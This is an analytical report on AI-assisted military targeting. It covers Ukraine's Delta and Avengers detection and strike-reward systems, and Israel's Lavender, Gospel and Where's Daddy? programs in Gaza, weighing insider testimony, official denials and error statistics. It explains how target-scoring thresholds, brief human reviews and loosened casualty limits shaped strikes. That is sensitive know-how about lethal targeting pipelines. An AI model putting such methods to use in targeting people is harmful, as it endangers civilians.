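| 50 seconds, against 20 minutes for German and Dutch forces | Not stated | A howitzer is ready to fire | A NATO official, relayed by Euromaidan Press |
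| 3–5 minutes, down from at least 20 | A unit reports an enemy position | The first artillery rounds leave the gun | Khartiia officer, August 2026, on Delta |

The slowest claim is probably the most useful, because it has a clear start and end and includes the firing. But it comes from one officer's recollection, and the Times published no logs. It also concerns artillery, although NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* applied it to drones. All four claims leave out the time before the report, when someone or something has to notice the target.

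The amount of checking lost with those 15 minutes depends on what people used to do in that time. In Aerorozvidka's early days, a sighting reached the guns through a chain of radio calls, and targets had often gone by the time anyone fired. Removing a relay like that removes no human judgement. Andreasen describes the American equivalent as a chain in which an intelligence section validates the report, a headquarters sets its priority and another cell assigns the weapon. Validation takes time, but it is also a check. With Delta, analysts can refine the identification while a strike crew prepares, so the crew may launch before the analysts finish.

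Speed can also protect civilians, because a newer sighting is more likely to match what is on the road. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers about 13 km in 20 minutes and 2 to 3 km in three to five minutes. The crew can also message whoever posted the marker and ask whether the vehicle has moved. Older entries are riskier. TechRadar reports that inaccurate markers piled up in Delta's early years because nobody verified them properly, and Andreasen warns that a stale coordinate or weak identification can send a drone to the wrong place even if the drone works perfectly.

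### The vehicles nobody is shown

Volunteers started Avengers in 2022 to find Russian vehicles in footage from roadside cameras. When the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, the team had to retrain the software on drone video, in which vehicles look smaller and are seen from above. By September 2024, it was automatically detecting 12,000 pieces of equipment a week, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*.

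At 12,000 vehicle detections a week, Avengers would make more than 600,000 a year, so the count must include many vehicles more than once. CSIS reported around the same time that soldiers entered more than 600,000 enemy objects a month in Delta. Even if every Avengers detection became an entry, that would be about 52,000 a month, or 9 percent of the total.

Reports of its accuracy have changed more in wording than in the figure given. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) gave an average detection time of 2.2 seconds and "70% accuracy for unique units". *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in August 2026, said the system detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time. Andreasen's version covers only vehicles and equipment visible in the video that Avengers processes.

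That restriction matters because Avengers may examine only a small share of Delta's streams. The ministry said Avengers handles more than 100,000 drone streams a month. *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that Delta carries more than 75,000 a day, or about 2.25 million a month. If both figures count streams in the same way, the share is only 4 or 5 percent. Calculating the 70 percent also requires a count of the vehicles actually present, which presumably comes from people labelling the footage. A truck that neither the people nor the software noticed wouldn't count as a miss.

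At a detection rate of 70 percent, the software gives no alert for 30 of every 100 visible vehicles. Kahn and colleagues define an error of omission as a failure to act because the automation raised no alarm. How many such errors occur depends on whether operators keep searching for themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tired operator would find 60 of the 100 vehicles unaided. If she keeps searching as carefully as before, and her misses are unrelated to the software's, together they find 88. The real total would probably be lower, because small and half-hidden vehicles are harder for both to detect. If she only waits for alerts, the total is 70, which is still more than she would find alone. But a fresh operator who could find 80 unaided would do worse by waiting.

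AI also affects which videos people open. In early 2025, CSIS reported that AI ranked live feeds by the number and intensity of events, such as combat or large troop movements, and moved feeds of relatively empty fields down the list. Some ranking is unavoidable because there is more video than anyone can watch, but quiet footage can matter to whoever approves a strike. Washing on a line may be the only sign that civilians live in a house, and a ranking by combat and troop movement would put that footage low on the list.

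An officer who carefully checks every marker may still never learn of a vehicle the software did not flag. If that vehicle is a Russian truck, Ukrainian forces lose an opportunity. Alerts can also endanger civilians by drawing the operator's attention to a vehicle and away from the people beside it.

### Points for filmed hits

The ministry uses Delta to run the scheme, officially called Army of Drones.Bonus or ePoints, that awards units points for hits they can prove on video. Strikes on soldiers, vehicles, weapons and shelters count, as do drones shot down. Frag Out! Magazine describes a competition among drone units in which those that destroy the most targets score highest.

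The scheme gives crews good reason to film their strikes and choose targets they can hit, but the ministry's list of what counts does not include calling off a doubtful attack. Reviewers see the video only after the strike, too late to prevent a mistake, and blurred footage may show that a drone hit a man without showing who he was.

The published totals are also hard to reconcile. The ministry counted 820,000 engagement reports over the past year, almost 240,000 of them about enemy personnel. Its monthly count of hits almost doubled between January and June 2026. Even if hits had stayed at January's level from February through May, the half-year total would be about 729,000. That would leave only 91,000 for the previous six months, although the government had claimed 130,000 verified targets in two months of 2025. The figures probably count different things, but the ministry doesn't explain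 the difference.

### From combat footage to training data

OCHI is a non-profit Ukrainian system that collects and analyses drone video. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters that by December 2024 it had gathered 2 million hours of video from more than 15,000 crews (RNZ, 2024). Dmitriev also advises the defence ministry, according to dev.ua. A thousand people working full time would need about a year to watch all the video at normal speed.

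Raw video is of limited use for training software to recognise vehicles until someone labels it. Avengers Labs, the ministry's training platform, held 5 million labelled frames in August 2026, most of them from Delta. That equals about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second, though developers normally choose frames that differ from one another. Volunteers and company staff did much of the labelling under common rules. The Avengers team also keeps separate test images, including some of tanks in bushes and under anti-drone nets.

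Once a company has trained its model there, its drones record new footage at the front, which can be labelled to train the next version. If an operator enters a civilian van as military and no labeller catches the mistake, later models can be trained on the error.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists two common uses for models trained this way. In one, the drone steers itself through the final approach to a target that an operator has acquired. In the other, it enters an assigned area to "autonomously detect a target, and act in accordance with the mission logic". That wording leaves unclear whether a person confirms the target. According to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, the government also wants computer vision on every drone at the front. The US company Palantir helped create the Dataroom.

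On 24 August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to secure access to Avengers Labs. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* says the first trial will turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that protect a defence site from "protestors and hostile actors". *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source as saying that Britain was also considering using the data for decision support and target identification.

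### What outsiders have checked

An independent assessment examined Delta after the ministry added Vezha and Avengers, but the ministry describes it as a cybersecurity check. It doesn't show how often Avengers misses a tank or mistakes a tractor for one. NATO exercises have tested whether Delta can exchange data with allied systems. Ten Ukrainian drone specialists brought Delta to a 2025 exercise in Estonia, where the drone forces eliminated two battalions in a day, according to CEPA, an American think tank. The result is good evidence of speed, but the published accounts give no error rate for the targets.

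Reporters and foreign officers have seen the software in use, and their accounts agree on how the steps fit together. But they saw only the units they had access to, and Andreasen takes his detection figures from the ministry. The sharpest criticism comes from the anonymous Ukrainian drone officer who told Euromaidan Press that trained models still missed much that people could see.

A fair test would be relatively simple. Several analysts would label every vehicle in a set of recorded flights without seeing the software's alerts, then compare their labels with its output. They would report false alarms as well as misses, with separate figures for clear summer footage and for footage with snow, smoke or tree cover. The Avengers team already uses a test set to measure false alarms. The ministry could publish those results without releasing the footage.

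## Insider testimony: target-generation systems in Gaza

Israel's Lavender program reportedly rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. Israeli officers can't check that rating by looking at video, as an analyst can when Ukraine's Avengers program flags a possible truck. Anonymous soldiers have described Lavender to journalists, but the Israeli military rejects the central parts of their accounts.

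### Four programs and the people who receive their output

Lavender and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) are target-generation systems, which use intelligence data to propose people or buildings as targets. "Where's Daddy?" detects when someone on a list comes home, and Fire Factory helps plan air raids.

| Program | What goes in | What comes out | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gospel | Intercepted messages, satellite and drone images, sensor data, social media | Coordinates of buildings, tunnels and rocket launchers | An intelligence analyst, then a senior officer |
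| Lavender | Surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people | A score from 1 to 100 for each person | An intelligence officer |
| Where's Daddy? | A list of names and the location of their phones | An alert when a listed person enters the family home | A targeting officer |
| Fire Factory | Targets that people have already approved | Bomb loads, an order of attack, aircraft for each target and a timetable | The officers who plan and approve the raid |

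The fullest account of the Gospel is a December 2024 Washington Post report based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people who knew the systems. The Gospel is built on hundreds of smaller algorithms. One searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried a rocket. A former officer said such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst could open a recommendation and see the information behind it, but the reports that reached senior commanders didn't show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm.

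Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the Gospel produced 100 a day, a rate 730 times as high. His comparison covers only quantity, and some of the extra targets may have been lawful ones that nobody previously had time to find.

Human Rights Watch (2024), citing press accounts, reports that the Gospel's output includes tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets". Intelligence analysts described power targets as civilian structures that the military bombs to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. If that is right, attacking such a building would be unlawful even if the software identified it perfectly, because the error is in people's choice of what to target.

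Abraham (2024) revealed Lavender and Where's Daddy? in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. His sources said that officers copied names from Lavender's lists into Where's Daddy? and other tracking programs. When a program detected a person's phone at home, usually at night, it alerted an officer, who marked the house for bombing. An officer could therefore check a man's identity well before the strike and not check it again. One source said he once added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

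Bloomberg described Fire Factory in July 2023, three months before the war. An Israeli military official told Bloomberg that human operators vet and approve the individual targets and raid plans. Since Fire Factory works from targets that people have already approved, it would spread any earlier mistake more efficiently but wouldn't add new targets.

### How a score becomes a list

In 2023 the head of the data-science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a program for finding "dangerous people" in a lecture at Tel Aviv University. He said his unit ranked the results and chose a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the program was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

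The program used a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Developers start with data on people the military already regards as militants, who are labelled "positive". Everyone else is unlabelled, including civilians and militants the military hasn't identified. The program looks for features that are more common among the positives and gives higher scores to other people who share them. The data contains no confirmed civilians, so developers can't use it alone to calculate how many civilians the program wrongly marks, and someone has to check a sample by hand.

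In a 2021 book about a target-generating machine, Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, gave examples of useful features, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones often and changing address often. The last two may separate militants from civilians in peacetime, but on 13 October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave. Families then moved repeatedly and swapped or lost phones. If Lavender still counted those features, civilians would have started to look more like militants within days. Nobody outside the military knows whether its developers corrected for this.

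Once everyone has a score, an officer picks a threshold and the program lists everybody above it. A hypothetical district of 100,000 residents, 2,000 of them fighters, illustrates what happens when the threshold is lowered.

| Threshold | Fighters listed | Others listed | Wrong names in the whole list | Wrong names among those just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 800 | 40 | 5 percent | n/a |
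| 80 | 1,300 | 150 | 10 percent | 18 percent |
| 70 | 1,600 | 500 | 24 percent | 54 percent |
| 60 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 53 percent | 88 percent |

Non-fighters outnumber fighters by 49 to 1 in this district. Even at a threshold of 70, the program wrongly lists only about one non-fighter in 200, but that is 500 people. As the threshold drops, there are fewer fighters left to find and many more civilians who slightly resemble one. Lowering it from 80 to 70 can therefore add several hundred names, more than half of them wrong, to a list that was 90 percent correct, while the list's overall accuracy still looks tolerable.

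A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that officers used the threshold in roughly this way. He said that superiors shouted at them for more targets, and that on days with too few targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lavender then began to list police officers and civil-defence workers.

Pressure to strike more targets reportedly came from Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, repeats a Yedioth Ahronoth report of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, reported 1,500 strikes, Netanyahu asked why there hadn't been 5,000. Halevi said the army didn't have that many approved targets, and Netanyahu replied that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down.

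Ben Daniel argues in this opinion essay that AI closed the gap and that killing on this scale would have been impossible without it. The anecdote supports the first claim better than the second, because a prime minister who doesn't care about targets could have ordered bombing without a list. The software could, however, supply a named target for each strike, which officers and lawyers could then approve one at a time.

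### What the six officers described

Abraham's investigation, published on 3 April 2024, draws on testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. Four of them said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. One officer, B., said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number kept changing with the threshold for marking someone as a militant.

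In earlier wars, according to these sources, the military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. For each one, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that he was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address and confirm that he was there. Intelligence staff could do that for a few dozen people. After the attack of 7 October, the military decided to treat every member of the military wing as a target, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, so it had no ready list of them.

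At first, officers used Lavender as one of several aids. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found 90 percent of them correct. The army then approved general use of the lists. From that point, the sources said, officers had to treat Lavender's output almost as an order and were not required to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the program had flagged a man.

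For suspected junior militants, the only remaining check was whether the target was male. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the target had been misidentified. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value" beyond a stamp of approval. A strike still required an estimate of how many civilians it would kill, and the sources said the army had loosened the limits on that number.

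Two of the officers defended the arrangement. One said it made sense to spend an officer's time on a senior commander but not on a junior militant. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right about any single name, since nobody has published an error rate for grieving analysts to compare with Lavender's 10 percent. But the harm also depends on the number of names. If analysts identified 50 men as senior commanders and were wrong about 15 percent of them, they would endanger seven or eight wrong men and the families living with them. A program that is wrong about 10 percent of 37,000 names endangers 3,700 men and their families.

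### What 90 percent covers

Those 3,700 are names on a list, and nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked, so the figure isn't an estimate of people killed by mistake. The size of the list also doesn't prove that it was mostly wrong, since the military itself says Hamas has tens of thousands of militants.

The sample was probably large enough. If it contained 300 names and 270 were correct, the standard error would be the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300, or 1.7 percentage points, and the 95 percent margin of error would be about 3.4 points. The list's true accuracy at that moment would then be between roughly 86.6 and 93.4 percent, or between 2,400 and 5,000 wrong names among 37,000.

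An officer who knows that, on average, about one in ten entries is wrong still can't tell whether a particular entry is. The risk also varies, since a man who barely passed the threshold is more likely to be a mistake than one scored near 100. The law requires the target to be verified for each attack, and testing several hundred other names doesn't meet that requirement.

The 90 percent figure also applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. For example, staff might have tested a list of 20,000 names and found 10 percent wrong. If officers later lowered the threshold and added 17,000 names, 30 percent of them wrong, the full list would contain 7,100 wrong names, or 19 percent. B.'s account of lower thresholds makes a rise like this likely, but he gave no numbers for it.

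The analysts who checked the results may also have missed some errors. Abraham doesn't explain what "manually" involved. If they relied on the same intercepted data as Lavender, they could have repeated its mistakes, for instance by attributing a phone to the wrong man.

B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the air force then bombed that person at home with his family. A sample that tested only whether the named man belonged to Hamas would not detect these mistakes, because the name would be correct even though someone else had the phone. If 90 percent of the names were correct and the right man was carrying the phone in 90 percent of those cases, only 81 percent of the strikes would be aimed at a militant. The second 90 percent is hypothetical, but any errors about who had the phone would add to the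 10 percent of names that were wrong.

### Who counts as an "operative"

The error rate also depends on the definition the checkers applied. Abraham writes that they tested the sample for "affiliation with Hamas", and elsewhere that 10 percent of the targets weren't members of its military wing. These are different standards, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers, clerks and rescue workers.

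In a hypothetical sample of 300 men, 210 belong to the military wing, 60 work for the Hamas government and 30 have no connection to Hamas. A checker who counts anyone affiliated with Hamas as a correct identification will find 270 correct, or 90 percent. One who counts only fighters will find 210, or 70 percent. At these rates, the same list of 37,000 names would contain 3,700 mistakes by the first standard and 11,100 by the second. The real split may have been much better or worse.

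The military's own rules use the narrower standard. They allow attacks on members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and on people who take a direct part in hostilities. Under these rules, a traffic policeman can't be attacked just because Hamas pays his salary.

A loose definition of a militant can also enter the program during training. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil-defence workers. The program would then learn to treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy and give high scores to other people with similar patterns. Raising the score threshold wouldn't remove these people, since their scores would be among the highest.

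### What 20 seconds could catch

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Sixty targets a day, which fits B.'s "dozens", would have taken him 20 minutes. The 20-second figure is B.'s estimate for his own work and covers the check for a male voice. He didn't claim that every officer worked at that speed.

The check would have removed some mistakes. If 100 of every 1,000 names were wrong and 25 of those were women, perhaps wives using their husbands' phones, 75 wrong names would remain among 975. That would lower the error rate from 10 to 7.7 percent for only about five and a half hours of work. But a policeman, a brother with a borrowed phone and a man with the same name as a militant would all pass. One of Abraham's sources said that Lavender had also marked some minors, and a teenage boy might pass too.

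It's unclear whether the 90 percent figure describes the list before or after this check. In either case, the only step left was the civilian-casualty estimate, which could not protect a civilian man whom Lavender had wrongly marked, because it counts the people around a target and assumes the target himself was correctly identified.

### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told Abraham that it doesn't use artificial intelligence to incriminate anyone. It denied having a kill list and said the programs are auxiliary tools for officers, who must examine each target independently.

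The IDF gave the Guardian a longer answer, which was published in full. It said that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". According to the IDF, its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law and in its own rules, and commanders must weigh the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike. The IDF also said that it chooses munitions with nearby civilians in mind, that most of its munitions are precision-guided, and that Hamas hides its men and equipment among civilians. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in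 their homes.

According to an IDF (2024) web page last updated on 19 October 2026, an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides on the strike after hearing from other specialists. The Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to consider, and the analyst must examine the basis of each suggestion. Neither program may be the sole basis for a target. The IDF says both programs make analysis more precise and reduce errors.

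The military disputes accounts of what Lavender does and how officers used it, but not that it exists. In UPI (2024), military spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets.

In its reply to the Guardian, the military denied using any system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. That is hard to reconcile with the lecture by a Unit 8200 officer, who described a machine that rates people by their resemblance to known militants. Such a rating is a prediction about whether a person is a militant. The military may have meant that Lavender is a different tool from the one in the lecture, though its denial wasn't limited to Lavender, or that a score doesn't count as an identification until an analyst accepts it.

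The military mostly cites its rules for using the system, while the six officers describe how officers used it in practice over several weeks. The accounts conflict because Abraham's sources say that the army authorised the shortcut. If an officer broke a rule only without his superiors' knowledge, both accounts could be accurate. The wording "sole basis" is also weaker than it looks. An officer who relied only on a score and a male voice could claim to have kept that rule, because he used two pieces of information. He would still have broken the requirement to examine each target independently.

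### What the Washington Post and Human Rights Watch added

+972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the newspaper's April 2024 articles aren't independent confirmation. The Washington Post did its own interviews, in which three people familiar with the systems confirmed that Lavender scores how likely each person is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They also named some of the features from Sariel's book.

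Two people told the Post that the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction and reduced this to one when the war began. Another person said that at times the only corroboration was that the target was male. A soldier reported that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Someone familiar with the work thought it acceptable in wartime to halve the checking, but said that "they sometimes cut all the work".

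The Washington Post also reported that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. The shortest of these times is nine times as long as B.'s 20 seconds. The figures may describe different units, weeks or ranks of target, or B.'s 20 seconds may have been one stage of a longer process. Either way, 20 seconds can't be taken as typical of the whole army.

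The Post's staffing figure allows a rough test of the argument that there was no time to check every target. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target centre. If 100 of them had checked Lavender's names for 12 hours a day, they would have had 16,800 hours in two weeks, or 27 minutes for each of 37,000 names. That isn't enough for the old procedure, and some names needed hours, but it is about 80 times as long as the 20-second check. Unless far fewer people were available, the short check also reflects a choice about what was worth an officer's time, as one of Abraham's sources openly said.

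Human Rights Watch spoke to experts and journalists and analysed material the military had published. It confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what Abraham's sources say Where's Daddy? does, but confirmed no further technical details. It warned that phone location can't reliably establish that a particular person is in a particular house, because people swap phones and cell-tower estimates are too coarse. It couldn't document when, where or how much the military used any of these tools. It called the learning method behind Lavender largely guesswork. That is fair for a score no one has checked, but the method can work well if developers test it honestly against a clear definition.

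None of this confirms the 37,000, the 90 percent or the sample, which still rest on Abraham's sources. The Post's interviewees are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether any of them were also Abraham's sources.

### Faces, voices and language models

Soldiers also used face recognition to find people whom Lavender had marked. One told the Post that his unit obtained real-time photographs of people inside their homes, by a method he wouldn't describe, and compared them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches appeared to be accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether the people identified were still active in Hamas. Face recognition can correct an error about who is holding a phone, but it can't reveal that Lavender has wrongly marked a civilian, because a match confirms only that the person at home is the one Lavender marked.

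The New York Times reported in April 2025 on several tools the military had tried out during the war. Officers looking for Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, used software that estimated his approximate location from the sound of his calls. People then decided to bomb the area without knowing exactly where in it he was. The air strike, on 31 October 2023, killed him and, according to the monitoring group Airwars, more than 125 civilians. The Times also described face recognition for partly hidden faces and an Arabic-language chatbot that could search messages and social media, both of which made mistakes.

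Israeli officers had known about the weakness in Arabic. An internal audit had found that some language programs misunderstood slang, two former senior officers told the Post. Hamas members often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the system couldn't tell coded conversations from ones about fruit. Unit 8200 meanwhile employed fewer Arabic specialists than before, who could have caught such errors.

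The Israeli military also used commercial models. The Associated Press reviewed internal company data and found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to 7 October, according to Fortune (2025). By July 2024 the military had doubled the data it stored on Microsoft's servers to more than 13.6 petabytes. The increase doesn't show how much of the use concerned targets, because translating intercepted calls, summarising reports and drafting supply orders would all add to it.

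### The film NAZA and the disclosures of 2026

The largest new body of testimony is *NAZA*, a documentary that Yuval Abraham made with Rachel Szor and the Guardian. Its title is the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. The film won the special jury prize at Venice in September 2026. Twenty-four Israeli military insiders appear in it with altered faces and voices. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) reports that the film-makers say they compared testimony with classified documents, investigated individual strikes and interviewed more than 100 people who knew the systems.

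WBOI's article on the film, *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), describes Where's Daddy? as technology that uses children's words to confirm that their father is at home. One soldier talks about hacking a 12-year-old girl's phone for this purpose. Earlier accounts described an alert based on the location of the target's own phone. The two could be successive checks. Listening in would give better evidence that the man was there, and would also tell the listener that a child was probably there.

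The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that the 24 witnesses talk about different things, with one describing an AI system for identifying Hamas operatives and another describing soldiers burning homes. The number 24 therefore overstates how many people corroborate any one claim. The newspaper also criticises the film-makers for not asking the military for comment before release. Abraham answered on Israeli television that the Guardian's editors had access to the raw material and that the identities and cases were verified (The Times of Israel, *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths*, 2026). Because Abraham also led the 2024 investigation, agreement between it and the film is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected journalists.

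In a detailed rebuttal on 1 October, the military said that artificial intelligence had never independently selected a target and that Lavender assists analysts and isn't a database of approved targets, according to JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*. The military added that the intelligence personnel in the film usually knew only the early stages of a strike, and that their accounts left out the planners, legal advisers and commanders involved later. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* makes the same argument and reports the Guardian's response that the participants included people involved in operations and final authorisation.

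This objection is strong against claims about what commanders finally approved, but much weaker against claims about Lavender. By the military's own account, an intelligence analyst must independently verify at an early stage that a man is a legitimate target. Intelligence officers are therefore the right witnesses to whether this verification took place. A lawyer or commander who reviewed the file later could catch a mistaken identity only if the file gave some reason to doubt it.

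### What six unnamed officers can establish

A few witnesses are enough to show that something happened. If six people with direct experience describe the same program, the same sample and the same check for a male voice, and other journalists later hear about the score and the male check from their own sources, it is reasonable to believe that some officers approved Lavender's names in this way. Several of the witnesses also incriminated themselves. B. had no obvious reason to lie about his review being useless, and he defended the method, though his testimony undermines it.

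Six witnesses can't show how common the practice was. If they all came from a target centre of about 300, they made up 2 percent of it, and they chose to talk to a journalist from an outlet critical of the war. Colleagues who spent hours on a file had less reason to come forward. A figure such as 90 percent is also secondhand. An officer may remember it correctly from a briefing without knowing who drew the sample or how they defined an operative.

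RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. Any written order approving general use of Lavender would show whether officers who skipped the checks were breaking the rules or following them. The worksheets from the sample would show its size and the threshold and definition it used. Any log of when an officer opened and approved each name would replace B.'s recollection of 20 seconds with thousands of measurements. Soldiers who have seen such records can't easily describe them in public, since Israeli law makes it a crime to discuss military technology without government approval.

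## Orders, strike counts and casualty records: what else changed in Gaza

The Israeli military loosened its rules for bombing Gaza before it began relying on Lavender. It issued the first order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Hamas fighters were still inside Israel. Abraham's sources say general approval to use Lavender's lists came about two weeks later. The orders therefore explain at least part of what changed, and the dispute is over how much of the rest came from software.

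### Who could approve a strike

The New York Times published the fullest reconstruction of those orders in December 2024. Its reporters reviewed dozens of military documents and interviewed more than 100 people, over 25 of whom had helped approve strikes. According to Ynet's summary of the investigation, *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*, the 1 p.m. order let mid-ranking officers attack thousands of locations, including those of lower-ranking Hamas members, whom the military had not treated as important targets in earlier campaigns.

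| Period | Civilians whom officers could put at risk |
|---|---|
| Before 7 October 2023 | Usually none, sometimes up to five, rarely ten or more per strike |
| From 1 p.m. on 7 October | Up to 20 per strike, on a mid-ranking officer's approval |
| From 10:50 p.m. on 8 October | The same, but no more than 500 a day across all strikes |
| From about 10 October | Up to 20 per strike, with no daily limit |
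| From November 2023 | Half the earlier number in strikes on low-priority targets |

In some strikes on Hamas leaders, senior officers knowingly put more than 100 civilians at risk.

Two of Abraham's sources had already described a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative Lavender marked, as Dawn relayed. The Times drew on documents as well as interviews, and the military confirmed to the paper that its rules for approving strikes had changed after 7 October. The military said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods, and cited the scale of the Hamas attack, the tunnels and the group's use of civilians as shields.

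A senior officer told the Times that in the first hours Israel believed its existence was at stake and also feared that Hezbollah would invade from Lebanon. Commanders wanted thousands of strikes in a short time, so they let lower-ranking officers approve strikes that normally needed a senior officer's approval, a change that required no software.

The daily limit of 500 civilians is harder to interpret. Israeli military sources called it a precaution to hold down the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, said that mid-level officers might have read it as a quota. At 20 civilians per strike, 25 strikes would have reached the limit. But Halevi reportedly gave a rate of 750 strikes a day for the first 48 hours, and at that rate the limit would allow an average of only 0.67 civilians per strike. It would therefore have restrained the bombing unless officers expected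 most strikes to harm nobody. That supports the military's explanation of the limit, but it also makes the limit's removal two days later more significant.

The Times illustrated the change with two attacks on the same man. In 2014, before bombing the house of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior member of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the military telephoned his neighbours and fired a small warning munition at the roof. Everyone got out, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023, the military gave no warning before bombing a house he was visiting. The strike killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby.

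### How officers estimated who was inside

A limit of 20 protects people only if the officer knows roughly how many are in the building. In earlier campaigns, staff tracked who was in a particular building. After 7 October, according to the Times, officers often used a simple statistical model based mainly on mobile-phone activity across a wide area.

Suppose phone activity in a neighbourhood has dropped by three quarters because most residents have fled. If the model applies that drop equally to every building, it counts six people in a block that normally houses 24. An officer may then follow the rule and approve a strike with six expected civilian deaths, well under his limit. But if no family in that block has left, the estimate is wrong and 24 people are inside.

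The Times also found that the military sometimes bombed targets only hours after identifying them, and six officers said the databases contained outdated addresses for suspected militants. Common Dreams, summarising the same investigation, adds that the military largely stopped firing warning shots and used more 1,000- and 2,000-pound bombs. A heavier bomb can kill people in neighbouring buildings even when the officer has chosen the right target.

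### A limit is not a quota

The best rebuttal of the Times is The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, by Charles Wald, a retired American general, and Geoffrey Corn, a specialist in the law of war (CERL, *Corn refutes claims that Israel's rules of engagement became more permissive*). They argue that a civilian-casualty threshold only determines who may decide on an attack. If the expected harm exceeds the threshold, the decision goes to a higher commander. Otherwise, the officer must still judge whether the attack is proportionate and take feasible precautions, and may refuse it.

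They are right that a limit of 20 does not mean that each strike killed 20. They also complain that the Times left out the attacks that commanders called off, though they don't say how many there were. But by their own reasoning, a threshold exists so that a more experienced commander reviews the riskier attacks. Raising it from five to 20 removes that review from every strike expected to kill between six and 20 civilians, however conscientious the lower-level officer is.

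Wald and Corn also say that the war itself had changed. Israel sent up to five divisions, about 100,000 troops, against 35,000 to 40,000 fighters in 24 battalions, and armies normally delegate authority to lower-ranking commanders in such campaigns. This reasonably explains faster approval of strikes near troops under fire, but it is a weaker explanation for bombing a junior militant at home at night, when he poses no immediate threat. Wald and Corn also drew on briefings that the Israeli military gave them during a visit, so their favourable view of its procedures is not independent.

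### Tighter limits from November 2023

The military began using fewer bombs in November 2023 and halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger in low-priority strikes. If the limit fell from 20 to ten, it was still double the five that officers had sometimes allowed before the war. According to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*, the official tolerance for civilian deaths remained above its pre-war level when the Times published.

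People often credit American pressure for the tightening. The Japan Times (2023) reported in early December that Vice President Kamala Harris and Secretary of State Antony Blinken had publicly urged a more precise offensive in southern Gaza, but the United States had not threatened to restrict military aid. The local health ministry counted about 900 people killed in air strikes from the Friday a truce ended to the following Monday.

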